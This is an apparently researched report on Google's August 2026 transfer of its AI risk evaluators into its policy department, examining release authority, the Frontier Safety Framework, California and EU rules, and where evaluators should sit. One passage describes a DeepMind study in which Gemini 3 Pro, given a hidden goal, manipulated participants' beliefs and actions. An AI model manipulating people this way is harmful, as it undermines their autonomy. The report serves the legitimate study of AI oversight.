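# Google's August 2026 transfer of its AI risk evaluators, compared with earlier reorganizations of safety and ethics teams

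## What Google moved in August 2026, and what staff and managers said about it

In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving its entire AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the department that handles public policy and lobbying. DeepMind builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. The team's roughly 90 people tested those models for dangerous abilities and studied how chatbots affect their users. Some of them objected to the move, and Google said it would help the team.

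Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta and OpenAI have all reorganized similar teams before. Outsiders often learn of such changes from employees who dislike them, and the company responds in a sentence or two. As a result, there are many public predictions but much less information about what happened to the work afterwards. The same is true so far of Google's August 2026 transfer.

Shopifreaks's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) reports that the Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, reviewed the internal email announcing the change. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that she also saw discussions on an internal message board, and dates the move to the following week. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) likewise gives early September, and describes the transfer as part of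 a wider reorganization. Shopifreaks and Blueprint for Free Speech both rely on the Journal, so their agreement about the 90 people and the objections adds little support to the original story, though that story is based on a document.

### The work of the AI responsibility team

Part of the team's job is to find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. In its job advert *Chemist*, Google DeepMind sought someone with a PhD in synthetic organic chemistry and at least two years of post-PhD research experience to play the attacker and try to get usable instructions out of a model. The hard parts of making a chemical warfare agent are getting the starting materials, carrying out the synthesis and turning the product into a weapon. A tester can question the model about one of these steps and judge whether the answer would get an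 amateur past the difficulty. Someone without the training could not tell a working answer from a plausible wrong one. The chemist then briefs the executives who make the "Go/No-Go" decision on release.

The post was in a DeepMind team called Responsible Development & Innovation. It is unclear from the advert whether that team is part of the group that Google moved, which is led by Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility. But the advert describes the kind of test that the Journal attributed to her group.

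The other part of the job concerns the psychological effects of chatbots. A recent DeepMind study of manipulation is one example, though it does not state which team the researchers worked in. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants first rated their opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques with one group, and not to deceive anyone or make things up with another. A comparison group instead turned over information cards, which were themselves slanted. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion again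 and took two tests of whether they would act on it, one of them with money.

The model could manipulate when told to, and in these settings it changed both what people believed and what they did. The number of manipulative moves it made did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a tester who only counts those moves in transcripts could badly misjudge a model. Results also differed by subject area and country, which led Akbulut and colleagues to argue for testing a model in the high-stakes settings where people are likely to use it. To do that, a tester has to know what the company plans to do with the model.

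The research was also tied to a product. Google had already included some of the results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and limits) and in its safety report on the model.

### What a reorganization can change

Google changed the evaluators' reporting line, the chain of managers who set their budget, priorities and promotions. The evaluators used to report to managers in an AI laboratory and now report to managers in a public policy department.

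An organization chart does not show evaluators' access, meaning their practical ability to use unreleased models, computing power and the developers' knowledge. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) recruit for a different safety team at DeepMind. They say their team can do research that would be hard to do outside a frontier lab because it has frontier models (the most capable ones), information about how the developers produced them, and a lot of computing power. A manager can guarantee the models and the computing power in writing, but the information is harder to guarantee. Much of it passes between people who work on the same thing and talk to each other, so evaluators could gradually get less of it without anyone deciding that they should.

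The chemist in the advert would advise the people who have release authority, the power to delay or block a model's launch, but would not have it. King is closer to having it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists her as co-chair, with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, of the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that reviews the laboratory's research and projects. Whether the council can stop a launch depends on Google's written rules. None of the reports on the transfer mentions a change to those rules or to King's seat.

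Reorganizations also differ in what happens to the team. A company can close the team and cut its jobs, disperse its members across other teams, or transfer the whole team to another department, as Google did here. A transfer looks like the mildest of these because the number of people doing safety work doesn't change when it happens. A count of jobs would therefore miss any harm, so one would have to look at how early the evaluators see a new model and who resigns over the following year.

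### The objections

News reports lead with the complaint that the move would weaken the evaluators' independence. Staff told managers this, according to Shopifreaks, but the summaries of the Journal's story do not explain how it would happen. The worry was probably about the role of global affairs, which deals with governments on Google's behalf. A finding that a Gemini model could help someone make a nerve agent would be awkward for that department when it argues about regulation, and its managers would now set the priorities of the people who might produce such a finding. The evaluators were hardly independent before, though, because they worked for the laboratory that builds Gemini and needs to release it. The transfer moves them closer to Google's interest in regulation and further from its interest in releasing the model.

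The second complaint was about access. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, team members feared they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so be less able to ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES reports that they also worried about their ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

This fear is fairly plausible given how Google tests its models. In July 2026, about six weeks before the news of the transfer, King told Axios for *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that no model had yet reached a critical capability level, a threshold of dangerous ability that Google defines in its safety rules. She cited evaluations that Google runs throughout development, which means testing unfinished models whose abilities are still changing. Evaluators can design a test for a new ability, such as using a new tool, within a week if the developers tell them as soon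 as they have trained it, but if they first learn of it from a launch plan, they have much less time and may not have thought to test for it at all.

Some of the staff not only complained but asked to move to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. These requests are the firmest evidence in the account, because they are something people did rather than something they expected. They show that some members cared more about staying near the research than about staying with their colleagues. It is unknown how many of the 90 asked.

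Google may have refused the requests because it wanted to keep the group's expertise together, since granting many of them would have left fewer evaluators to do the team's work. But the refusals also meant that people who believed they would do worse work in global affairs had to move there or leave the company. An unsigned Daily News summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, mentions fears that people would leave, which are plausible, but it gives no references.

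Apart from the refused requests, the objections are all predictions, made before the move by people with a personal stake in it. The predictions could still be right, because the evaluators knew better than anyone how much of their work depended on being close to the Gemini developers. But they could not yet know what it would be like to work for global affairs.

### Google's answer

Google denied that the reshuffle would affect its safety programmes. It told the Journal that many teams across the company work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

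Staff were worried about distance from the people who build Gemini, but Google's short statement was about closeness to other responsibility teams. Both could be right, since a group can gain colleagues who do similar work while having less contact with the people whose work it is supposed to test. By saying "inform", Google described an advisory role like the one in the chemist's advert, without promising the team a say in what the company releases.

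The objection that staff raised in 2026 closely resembles the reason Google gave for an earlier reorganization. In April 2024, it moved responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Google said in the same announcement that other responsibility teams had moved to a central Trust and Safety group, so it was not then following a single principle about where such teams belong. The global affairs department had also housed this kind of work before. Its office of compliance and integrity included an earlier review team, Responsible Innovation, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

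The one concrete assurance on access seems to have been that the team would keep its use of DeepMind's computing resources, according to Daily News. Daily News also reports that safety teams for model behaviour, privacy and security are staying in the laboratory. The only source is an unsigned summary, so this deserves some caution. If it is correct, it settles the easiest part of access, the computing power to run tests, but not the staff's complaint, which was about knowing which tests to run.

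A good deal of safety work stayed near the models. Farquhar and Shah were hiring in July for the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Rohin Shah leads. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The team concentrates on more severe harms from more advanced systems than the rest of DeepMind does, and it lists the first suite of dangerous capability evaluations among its past work. The group that Google moved into the lobbying department tests current models for CBRN risks and studies their users, and no report mentions the alignment researchers moving with it. The staff who asked for a transfer presumably had teams somewhat like Shah's in mind.

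Before the news broke, King told Axios that if Google found a model reaching a critical capability level without appropriate protections in place, "then we would not be launching". As stated, that commitment applies wherever her team is placed in the company, but in practice it depends on someone noticing that a model has reached the level. The same article quotes Owen Larter, DeepMind's senior director of frontier AI policy and global affairs, on the need for rigorous testing before release. DeepMind's evaluators and policy staff were thus already presenting the company's work to the press alongside each other, though they did so from inside the laboratory.

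### The wider reorganization of DeepMind

The transfer came three weeks after the largest change of leadership at DeepMind in years. On August 5 Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contained messages to staff from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and from Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since co-founding it. Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of the laboratory to become DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai and overseeing Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left to start a company.

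The next day Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu held a meeting for everyone at DeepMind. They said that daily work would remain the same and that several nontechnical teams would move out of the laboratory and into Google's corporate reporting structure, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting who spoke to Kenrick Cai of Reuters. Cai's article, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, does not name those teams. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the AI responsibility team was one of them. The timing and direction of its move fit, but "nontechnical" would be an odd word for a group that runs weapons-related tests on unreleased models. Google's managers may have seen the team that way, or they may have decided on its transfer separately, later in the month.

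Delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro were behind all this. Google had announced the model in May and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and by August it had missed three deadlines in all, Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Internal tests had shown the model still trailing its rivals in areas such as coding, according to Cai's sources. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had told hundreds of employees in April that the laboratory needed to move faster.

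DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan saw the leadership change as a loss of independence from Google, and one called it a small step in a trend already under way. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Relations between staff and management were already poor. In April Google had signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees signed a letter against it, and a group in the London office began a union drive in May. Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the contract in June. Employees who had opposed the contract had little reason to trust the next reassurance, and some of the anger about the transfer may have been left over from that dispute.

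If the evaluators had stayed at DeepMind, they would have worked in a laboratory run by Kavukcuoglu instead of Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on its major decisions, a Google spokesperson told Reuters, and he has to release a flagship model that is already late. Someone who worries about commercial pressure on safety testing could object to either arrangement. The leadership change also makes it hard to isolate the effects of the transfer. If Google's safety reports become less detailed or come out later after September 2026, the transfer, the new leadership, the departures and the rush to catch up could each be a cause.

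Nobody seems to have reported on the team since it was due to move. There is no published account from September to early December 2026 of who in global affairs now manages it, how many of the 90 have left, or whether the evaluators still see as much of Gemini's development as before.

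## What Google's rules and the law say about who can stop a model release

King's promise not to launch a model at a critical capability level without appropriate protections is backed by Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its strongest models. Under the current version, 3.1, Google can release such a model to outside users only after an "appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not say which body this is, though elsewhere it names a forum that approves releases and several councils that give advice.

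### Testers, the launch forum and the councils

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes how Google tested a model it released in November 2025. Automated tests ran throughout training and afterwards. Specialists from outside the development team also red-teamed the model, which means they attacked it by hand to look for weaknesses, and gave the developers their main findings. The model then went through ethics and safety reviews before its release. To launch, it had to meet fixed child safety thresholds set by expert teams, but the card mentions no such thresholds for the other content rules.

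Outside groups also test Gemini models. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other independent evaluators, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). In a filing with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, Google (2025) wrote that such groups design their own tests and that their results go to "governance groups" as well as to the internal team. An outside warning could therefore reach decision-makers without passing through King's managers, though Google decides when to invite these groups. Some outside testers of the earlier Gemini 1.5 worked on it full-time, while others spent only a day or two a week on it.

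Google wrote in its February 2026 progress report that DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", so the forum can presumably refuse them too. This is the closest Google has come to publishing who can stop a release. It does not say who sits on the forum, whether evaluators have a vote or whether anyone can overrule it. Applications that use the models go through separate reviews. The forum was part of DeepMind, so unless Google has moved it as well, the evaluators now bring their findings to a forum in another department.

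The councils mostly advise. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which King and Ibrahim still co-chaired in March 2026, applies Google's AI Principles, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes it as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which concentrates on extreme risks from future systems. The AGI Futures Council is more senior, with members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, and makes recommendations about the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its members could raise a general worry with the people who run the company, but they have no published role in decisions about a particular model.

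Policy executives were involved in this work before the transfer, and the department that received the evaluators was already familiar with the rules they apply. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a short biography that was online by May 2026, gives Lue's title as vice president of Frontier AI Global Affairs at Google DeepMind. Lue, a lawyer and formerly DeepMind's general counsel, oversaw its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. It is unclear whether King's group was one of them. If it was, its managers already combined safety with policy, and the main change in August was that they would no longer do so from inside the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the framework, credits King and Lue among the leaders of the work and thanks Kent Walker, then Google's president of global affairs, for his contribution.

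### The five steps of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google applies the framework at several points before and after a model's release. The first step is risk identification, in which Google identifies severe harms the model could contribute to. It currently lists four areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for models that greatly speed up AI research or could undermine human control. For each area, Google writes scenarios and sets thresholds, mainly the critical capability levels. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked capability levels" in two areas, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

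The next step is the inherent risk assessment, in which Google examines what the model could do without protections. Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats this for a later version only if that version is noticeably more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Evaluators try to bring out abilities that a determined user might find, for example by giving the model tools and extra computing power. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to give warning before a model reaches that level.

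These assessments involve a good deal of judgment. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in one version of a cybersecurity test but did not solve any of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Google DeepMind reported that the model had met the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level. That conclusion may well have been right, but someone had to decide to give more weight to the newer result.

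Once a model crosses an alert threshold, Google has to analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans rely on mitigation, the third step. Google can protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and it can limit misuse by training the model to refuse some requests or by monitoring accounts. Under version 3.1, a response plan may also include changing the alert threshold if Google considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, suggested additional assessments in that situation. There is a good reason to move a threshold, since one that every new model crosses no longer gives any warning. But moving it also lets whoever draws up the plan influence how soon the next warning comes.

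In the fourth step, residual risk assessment, Google assesses how much danger remains with the protections in place and tests whether people can get around them. For a model at a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Google then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, the risk is acceptable if the model has reached no threshold. If it has reached a misuse threshold, the governance function considers how well the protections work, how wide the release would be and what rival models can already do. Google may count the added risk as low if another company's public model is equally capable and less protected. External releases need approval, but Google can keep using or developing the model internally without it. For risks from AI research and loss of control, high-risk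 internal uses also need approval.

If no model had reached a critical level by July 2026, as King said, the governance function had presumably never had to rule on a safety case before a Gemini release. For severe risks, the outcome has so far depended on the second step, where evaluators judge whether a model is below that level. If they missed an ability, the later steps would not be triggered. The staff's complaint about access to the developers' work is therefore more serious than it first looks, and probably matters more than who sits on which council.

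### The missing names

The governance section of version 3.1 is three sentences long. In it, Google describes its governance structure as well established and comprehensive, with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with escalation procedures, but does not mention any person, council or department.

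Google used to publish more detail. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named three bodies that could review and approve a response plan: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Trust & Compliance Council for Google as a whole. These were examples, so Google could choose which to ask, but readers could still see that the council King co-chairs might refuse a plan. Version 2.0 also allowed a plan to put a model's release or further development "on hold" until Google had adequate protections.

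Version 3.0, published seven months later, no longer named who might approve a safety case or mentioned a hold. King was one of the three executives who announced it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google reviews safety cases before external launches when a model reaches a relevant critical level, but they did not specify who reviews them. Other changes tightened the rules. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before general release, while the later versions require it before external releases more broadly and before some internal uses.

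The most direct criticism of version 3.1 came from a staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The blog post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an overall improvement, mainly for its lower thresholds and tighter security, but finds the governance section lacking in detail. It points out that Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticizes the commitment to involve outside experts "as needed" as vague.

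Google could name a role in the document, or at least say which department the role belongs to, even if naming a council would soon make the document out of date. Google might raise that objection, and the August reshuffle would support it. The company may well have detailed internal rules, as it claims, but outsiders can't check them.

Other developers have similar gaps. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reviewed the frameworks of five companies, including Google DeepMind. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". The institute's earlier comparison, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), includes a clearer rule from OpenAI, where the board's safety committee "may reverse a decision" by management. That comparison still listed the three councils from version 2.0 of Google's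 framework, about two months after Google had removed them.

Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared since. Google now promises to review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027. In Version 3.0, it promised to update the framework that often.

### What SB 53 and the EU code add

Two sets of outside rules affect Google's internal governance. One is SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. The other is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks to meet these obligations, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework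 v3.1*. Google apparently has not, so its Frontier Safety Framework seems to serve both purposes.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures that staff carry out the process. The law leaves the design of that governance to the company, and three general sentences describing it may be enough to comply. The law does not require Google to give evaluators a veto, put them in a particular department or name the person who can stop a release.

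SB 53 also does not specifically require a company to announce a change in reporting lines. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. But Google's framework mentions no department, so Google could move 90 evaluators without changing it. If version 2.0's list of councils had still been in force, a reorganization that abolished one of them would have made the framework inaccurate, and Google would probably have had to correct it publicly.

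The EU code goes further by requiring each signatory to define who oversees, manages and monitors severe risks at each level of the organization, and to describe this division in its framework. The signatory must also give those people adequate resources, including staff, information and computing power. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has drafted a sample framework for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), with separate headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. Google's sentence about responsibilities is close to the code's wording, but version 3.1 of its framework doesn't mention evaluators' resources or risk culture.

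The duty to provide resources is the provision in either set of rules that relates most closely to the staff's complaint. If evaluators in global affairs could no longer see how Gemini's developers work, Google could fall short of the code even if the evaluators kept their computing power.

The code's provisions on independence, however, might count slightly in favour of the transfer. One way to satisfy them is to make an executive who does not also run research or product development responsible for monitoring risk, as in the three lines model of risk management. The head of a public policy department meets that condition, unlike the head of DeepMind. But the condition does little to address a lobbying department's own interest in the findings.

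If the transfer changed the division of responsibility that Google has described to the EU, Google should have sent an updated description to the European Commission's AI Office. The public might see only a summary of the update. The office may therefore already know who now oversees the evaluators, even though nobody has published that information.

### If evaluators and developers disagree

Under version 3.1, Google could not release a model that had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons until the governance function had accepted the remaining risk. But the published rules do not specify who decides whether a model has reached that level if, for example, the evaluators conclude that a new Gemini model has and its developers answer that the test was unrealistic.

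Before the transfer, the head of DeepMind could have settled a dispute over a release, since both sides worked for him. Now Pichai is presumably the only executive above both. This could help the evaluators, because a senior executive with no model to release could take their case to him. It could also leave them with a manager who has little wish to fight DeepMind over a technical finding.

SB 53 gives some protection to employees who assess severe risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. As a California employment law, it may not protect the many DeepMind employees who work in London. Evaluators would also have to think a danger was very grave before reporting it this way. Most disagreements about test results are less serious, and Google would probably settle them in a meeting without publishing the outcome.

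## Arguments about where risk evaluators should sit in a company

Companies and writers on AI governance have argued for placing risk evaluators inside the AI laboratory, in a central unit that serves the whole company, or in a unit that reports to the board of directors. Others think the choice matters little without laws and outside testing. Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements directly at AI companies, so the case for each rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and information.

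### Four positions

Evaluators who work in the laboratory can see a model while it is still changing. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate checks on the model itself as the fastest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways to prompt models and get around their safeguards. These checks also need scarce specialists and close ties to the training process. By their figure, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an evaluator who hears about a new one a month late has lost more than a quarter of the cycle. Developers may also take a bad result more seriously if it comes from someone whose work they know.

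A central unit gives up some of this closeness but can set one standard for all of a company's products. This matters because the same model can be harmless in one product and risky in another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may need an independent check. A central unit can also learn from the misuse of one product and warn the teams running another. When Google moved some of its responsibility teams into Trust and Safety in 2024, it promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". The argument is weaker for chemical weapons, where much of the danger comes from information contained in the model itself. A unit organized around products could start testing for that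 danger too late.

In both places, the evaluators work for an executive who has other reasons to care about their results. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposes an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett points out that the people building a model often run the tests during training. They want to release it quickly and may play down a worrying result without realizing it. Outside directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. An internal auditor could attend discussions of test results, interview staff and tell the board whether the company was following its safety framework.

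Schuett's auditors would check whether the tests run by the chemist in DeepMind's advert were any good and whether anyone had acted on them, rather than run the tests themselves. A company could go further and have the evaluators themselves report to the board, but then they might end up judging their own work. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that an organization should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The same problem can arise within a company, because evaluators who helped design a safeguard are badly placed to tell the board later that it doesn't work.

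Supporters of outside checks think that moving evaluators within a company will not help much. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", because companies design their tests to confirm that a model is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more cautiously that insiders have the access they need but are hard to believe because of their conflict of interest, while outsiders are more credible but often lack enough access. It proposes outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information. There is some evidence that outside testing helps, since government institutes in Britain and the United States have found problems before release that developers then fixed.

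But outsiders cannot yet take over. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers who restricted what outside evaluators could see and demanded results very quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, but there are already disputes over what these evaluators may publish. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits for catastrophic risk, but only from 2028. California's new system for approving outside verifiers doesn't require any developer to use one. For at least another year, much will depend on the companies' own evaluators, so where they sit in the company will still matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* also treats outside audits as an addition to internal safety work.

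### The three lines model

Schuett's proposal comes from the three lines model, a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is common in banking and many other industries. The first line is the people who make and sell the products. They take the risks and have to manage them. The second line gives them expert help, but also monitors and challenges how they manage risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. Unlike the first two, it is not part of management.

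Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, assigns these roles within an AI developer. The risk takers are the research leads, the product managers and the executives in charge of research and products. The overseers are the risk management, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer responsible for the whole process. The auditors would need some knowledge of AI. Large technology companies, including Alphabet, already had internal audit teams at the time, though such teams often neglected AI's risks to society. Schuett recommended adding AI specialists to the existing teams, so Google could probably give its board an independent source of information without creating a new department.

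Schuett writes that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could act as overseers but rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, and that companies should "arguably avoid" giving them that role. By this standard, neither King's group nor the policy department that received it is an obvious second line.

Before the move, the AI responsibility team did second-line work, testing and challenging what the developers had built, but it sat in the first line, with the head of DeepMind in charge of both groups. The team is now outside the first line, a separation that the EU code of practice favours for people who assess risk. However, the evaluators did not report to the board before the move and, as far as anyone has reported, still do not. In the same code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats assurance to the board as a separate job, for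 someone such as a head of internal audit, and the transfer does not fill it.

A proper second line also needs a leader whose main job is controlling risk. At G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, a four-person board oversees frontier models. Its members are the company's top lawyer, its technology risk manager and two executives who work on responsible AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still scored G42 at only 25% for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. But none of the four jobs appears to be a lobbying role, whereas Google's evaluators now work in a department whose main business is dealing with governments.

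The three lines of defense model may not deserve much trust. Schuett found no high-quality studies on whether it reduces risk, and some critics think it creates a false sense of security because people in each line can assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Another criticism is that overseers may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them. The Google staff who objected to the transfer had a very similar worry.

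### A worrying result two weeks before launch

A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. Suppose that two weeks before the launch of a new Gemini model, a chemist on the evaluation team asks it to correct a failed step in making a chemical weapon. The model gives useful advice in four of ten attempts, while its predecessor never did. The developers object that the chemist's questions contained hints that an amateur could not have supplied. A trial with inexperienced volunteers and a harmless substitute chemical would resolve the dispute, but it would take a month. Assume that DeepMind's Launch Review forum must approve the release wherever the evaluators work, and that Kavukcuoglu or Pichai can also hold it back.

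If the evaluators work in the laboratory, their manager and the developers hear about the result the same day. A developer may remember that the training data included a new collection of chemistry papers, which would make the result more believable. Kavukcuoglu hears soon afterwards and can delay the launch himself, but he has the most to lose from a delay. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes a focus on quick results under his leadership and a planned investment of $205 billion in 2026. He could also lose staff over another delay, since several top researchers had already left for rival laboratories by August, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The evaluators' manager depends on him for the team's budget. Both may be tempted to train the model to refuse such questions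 and launch on time, without finding out how well the refusals work.

In a central trust and safety unit, the head of the unit hears the evaluators' findings first. This manager will have to deal with any misuse after the launch, so missing a real danger would be a serious failure, while a month's delay to Gemini would do the unit little harm. A firm warning is therefore more likely. The unit might be able to keep the model out of particular products, but it would have to persuade the forum to hold back the model itself. It would also find it harder to answer the developers' objection, because the chemist may have had time to run the test only once if the unit received the model late.

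In global affairs, King hears first and then tells her superior in the policy department. Neither has a published power to stop the launch, so they have to take the result to the forum or to Pichai. The policy executive has a strong reason to ask for a delay, because if someone used Gemini in a chemical attack, global affairs would have to explain it to governments. But a written finding that the model had reached a critical capability level would be awkward, because the EU code requires Google to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it goes on sale, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The executive might therefore prefer to delay the launch without saying why, or to describe the result more mildly, for example by saying the model had only met the alert threshold.

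If the evaluators report to the board, the head of their unit can call the chair of the relevant committee that day. The unit head has no product to release and no bill to argue about, and a false alarm would mainly damage their credibility. But the directors may not be due to meet within the two weeks, and few of them could judge a dispute about hints in a chemistry question. They would probably ask Pichai to wait while someone else looked into it. Haste can hurt them as well as delay. Schuett recalls that Alphabet's shares fell by 9%, or about $100 billion, after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The main drawback of this arrangement would come later, if developers stopped talking freely to people who might report them to the board.

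An outside tester could change the outcome wherever the evaluators sit. If the UK AI Security Institute had tested the same model and found the same thing without giving it hints, the developers would have no good answer left. No manager could quietly drop the matter, because people outside the company would know about it.

### Independence from developers and from lobbyists

Moving the evaluators out of the laboratory seems to make them somewhat more independent, because Kavukcuoglu, who wants to release Gemini, no longer controls their budget and promotions. Schuett reports that critics of the three lines model have complained that overseers too close to profit-seekers adopt their attitude to risk, and some distance should help with that. However, Pichai is still in charge of both departments, and he also wants Gemini to succeed.

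In exchange, the evaluators may lose access, as staff feared. The transfer could therefore help when developers dispute the evaluators' result, as in the example, but do harm when a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for. Missing such an ability is probably the more serious problem, because a manager's independence only helps once there is a finding to defend.

A lobbying department has its own conflict of interest, mostly over what the public and legislators learn. Its staff have little reason to want a dangerous model on the market, but they have a stake in bills such as the FRONTIER AI Act, which would require large developers to undergo outside assessments every six months. The evaluators' results could be used as evidence for or against such a bill, so the staff have a reason to care how the team words a finding and when the finding comes out. They might also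 discourage research on a subject that legislators are about to take up. The team's studies of how chatbots affect users seem more exposed to this pressure than its weapons tests, because the studies can embarrass Google even when they give it no reason to delay a launch.

One argument for placing the evaluators in the policy department is that its staff need accurate results, at least in private, because they deal with the same officials for years and lose credibility if Google's claims about safety prove false. The evaluators also might not have been free to speak if they had stayed in the laboratory. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they can say.

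Google could have avoided much of the conflict by putting the evaluators under an executive responsible only for risk and guaranteeing them early access to models. Its internal auditors could then have checked the arrangement and told the board whether it worked. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits, which cover matters such as who can override a decision, as the cheapest kind of audit and the least disruptive to releases.

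### Five questions to ask about each reorganization

People who disagree about the best place for evaluators would still want to know much the same things about a particular reorganization:

1. Did the company keep the people? What counts is how many were still there a year later, and whether the specialists who would be hardest to replace were among them.
2. Did the team keep its remit? Evaluators can keep their jobs and their team's name but spend more of their time writing policy papers and less of it testing models.
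3. Did it keep its access? The hardest part to find out is how early the evaluators hear about a new model and whether developers still answer their questions.
4. Did it keep whatever release authority it had? If the evaluators could only advise, one can ask whether they still had a route to someone who could delay a launch. King's reported assurances about the transfer covered the other four questions but not this one, judging by the account of Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*.
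5. Could its members still publish? The real test is a result that embarrasses the company, and whether the managers who would have to defend the company in public can also block or rewrite the paper.

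## Google's earlier reorganizations of its AI ethics and review teams

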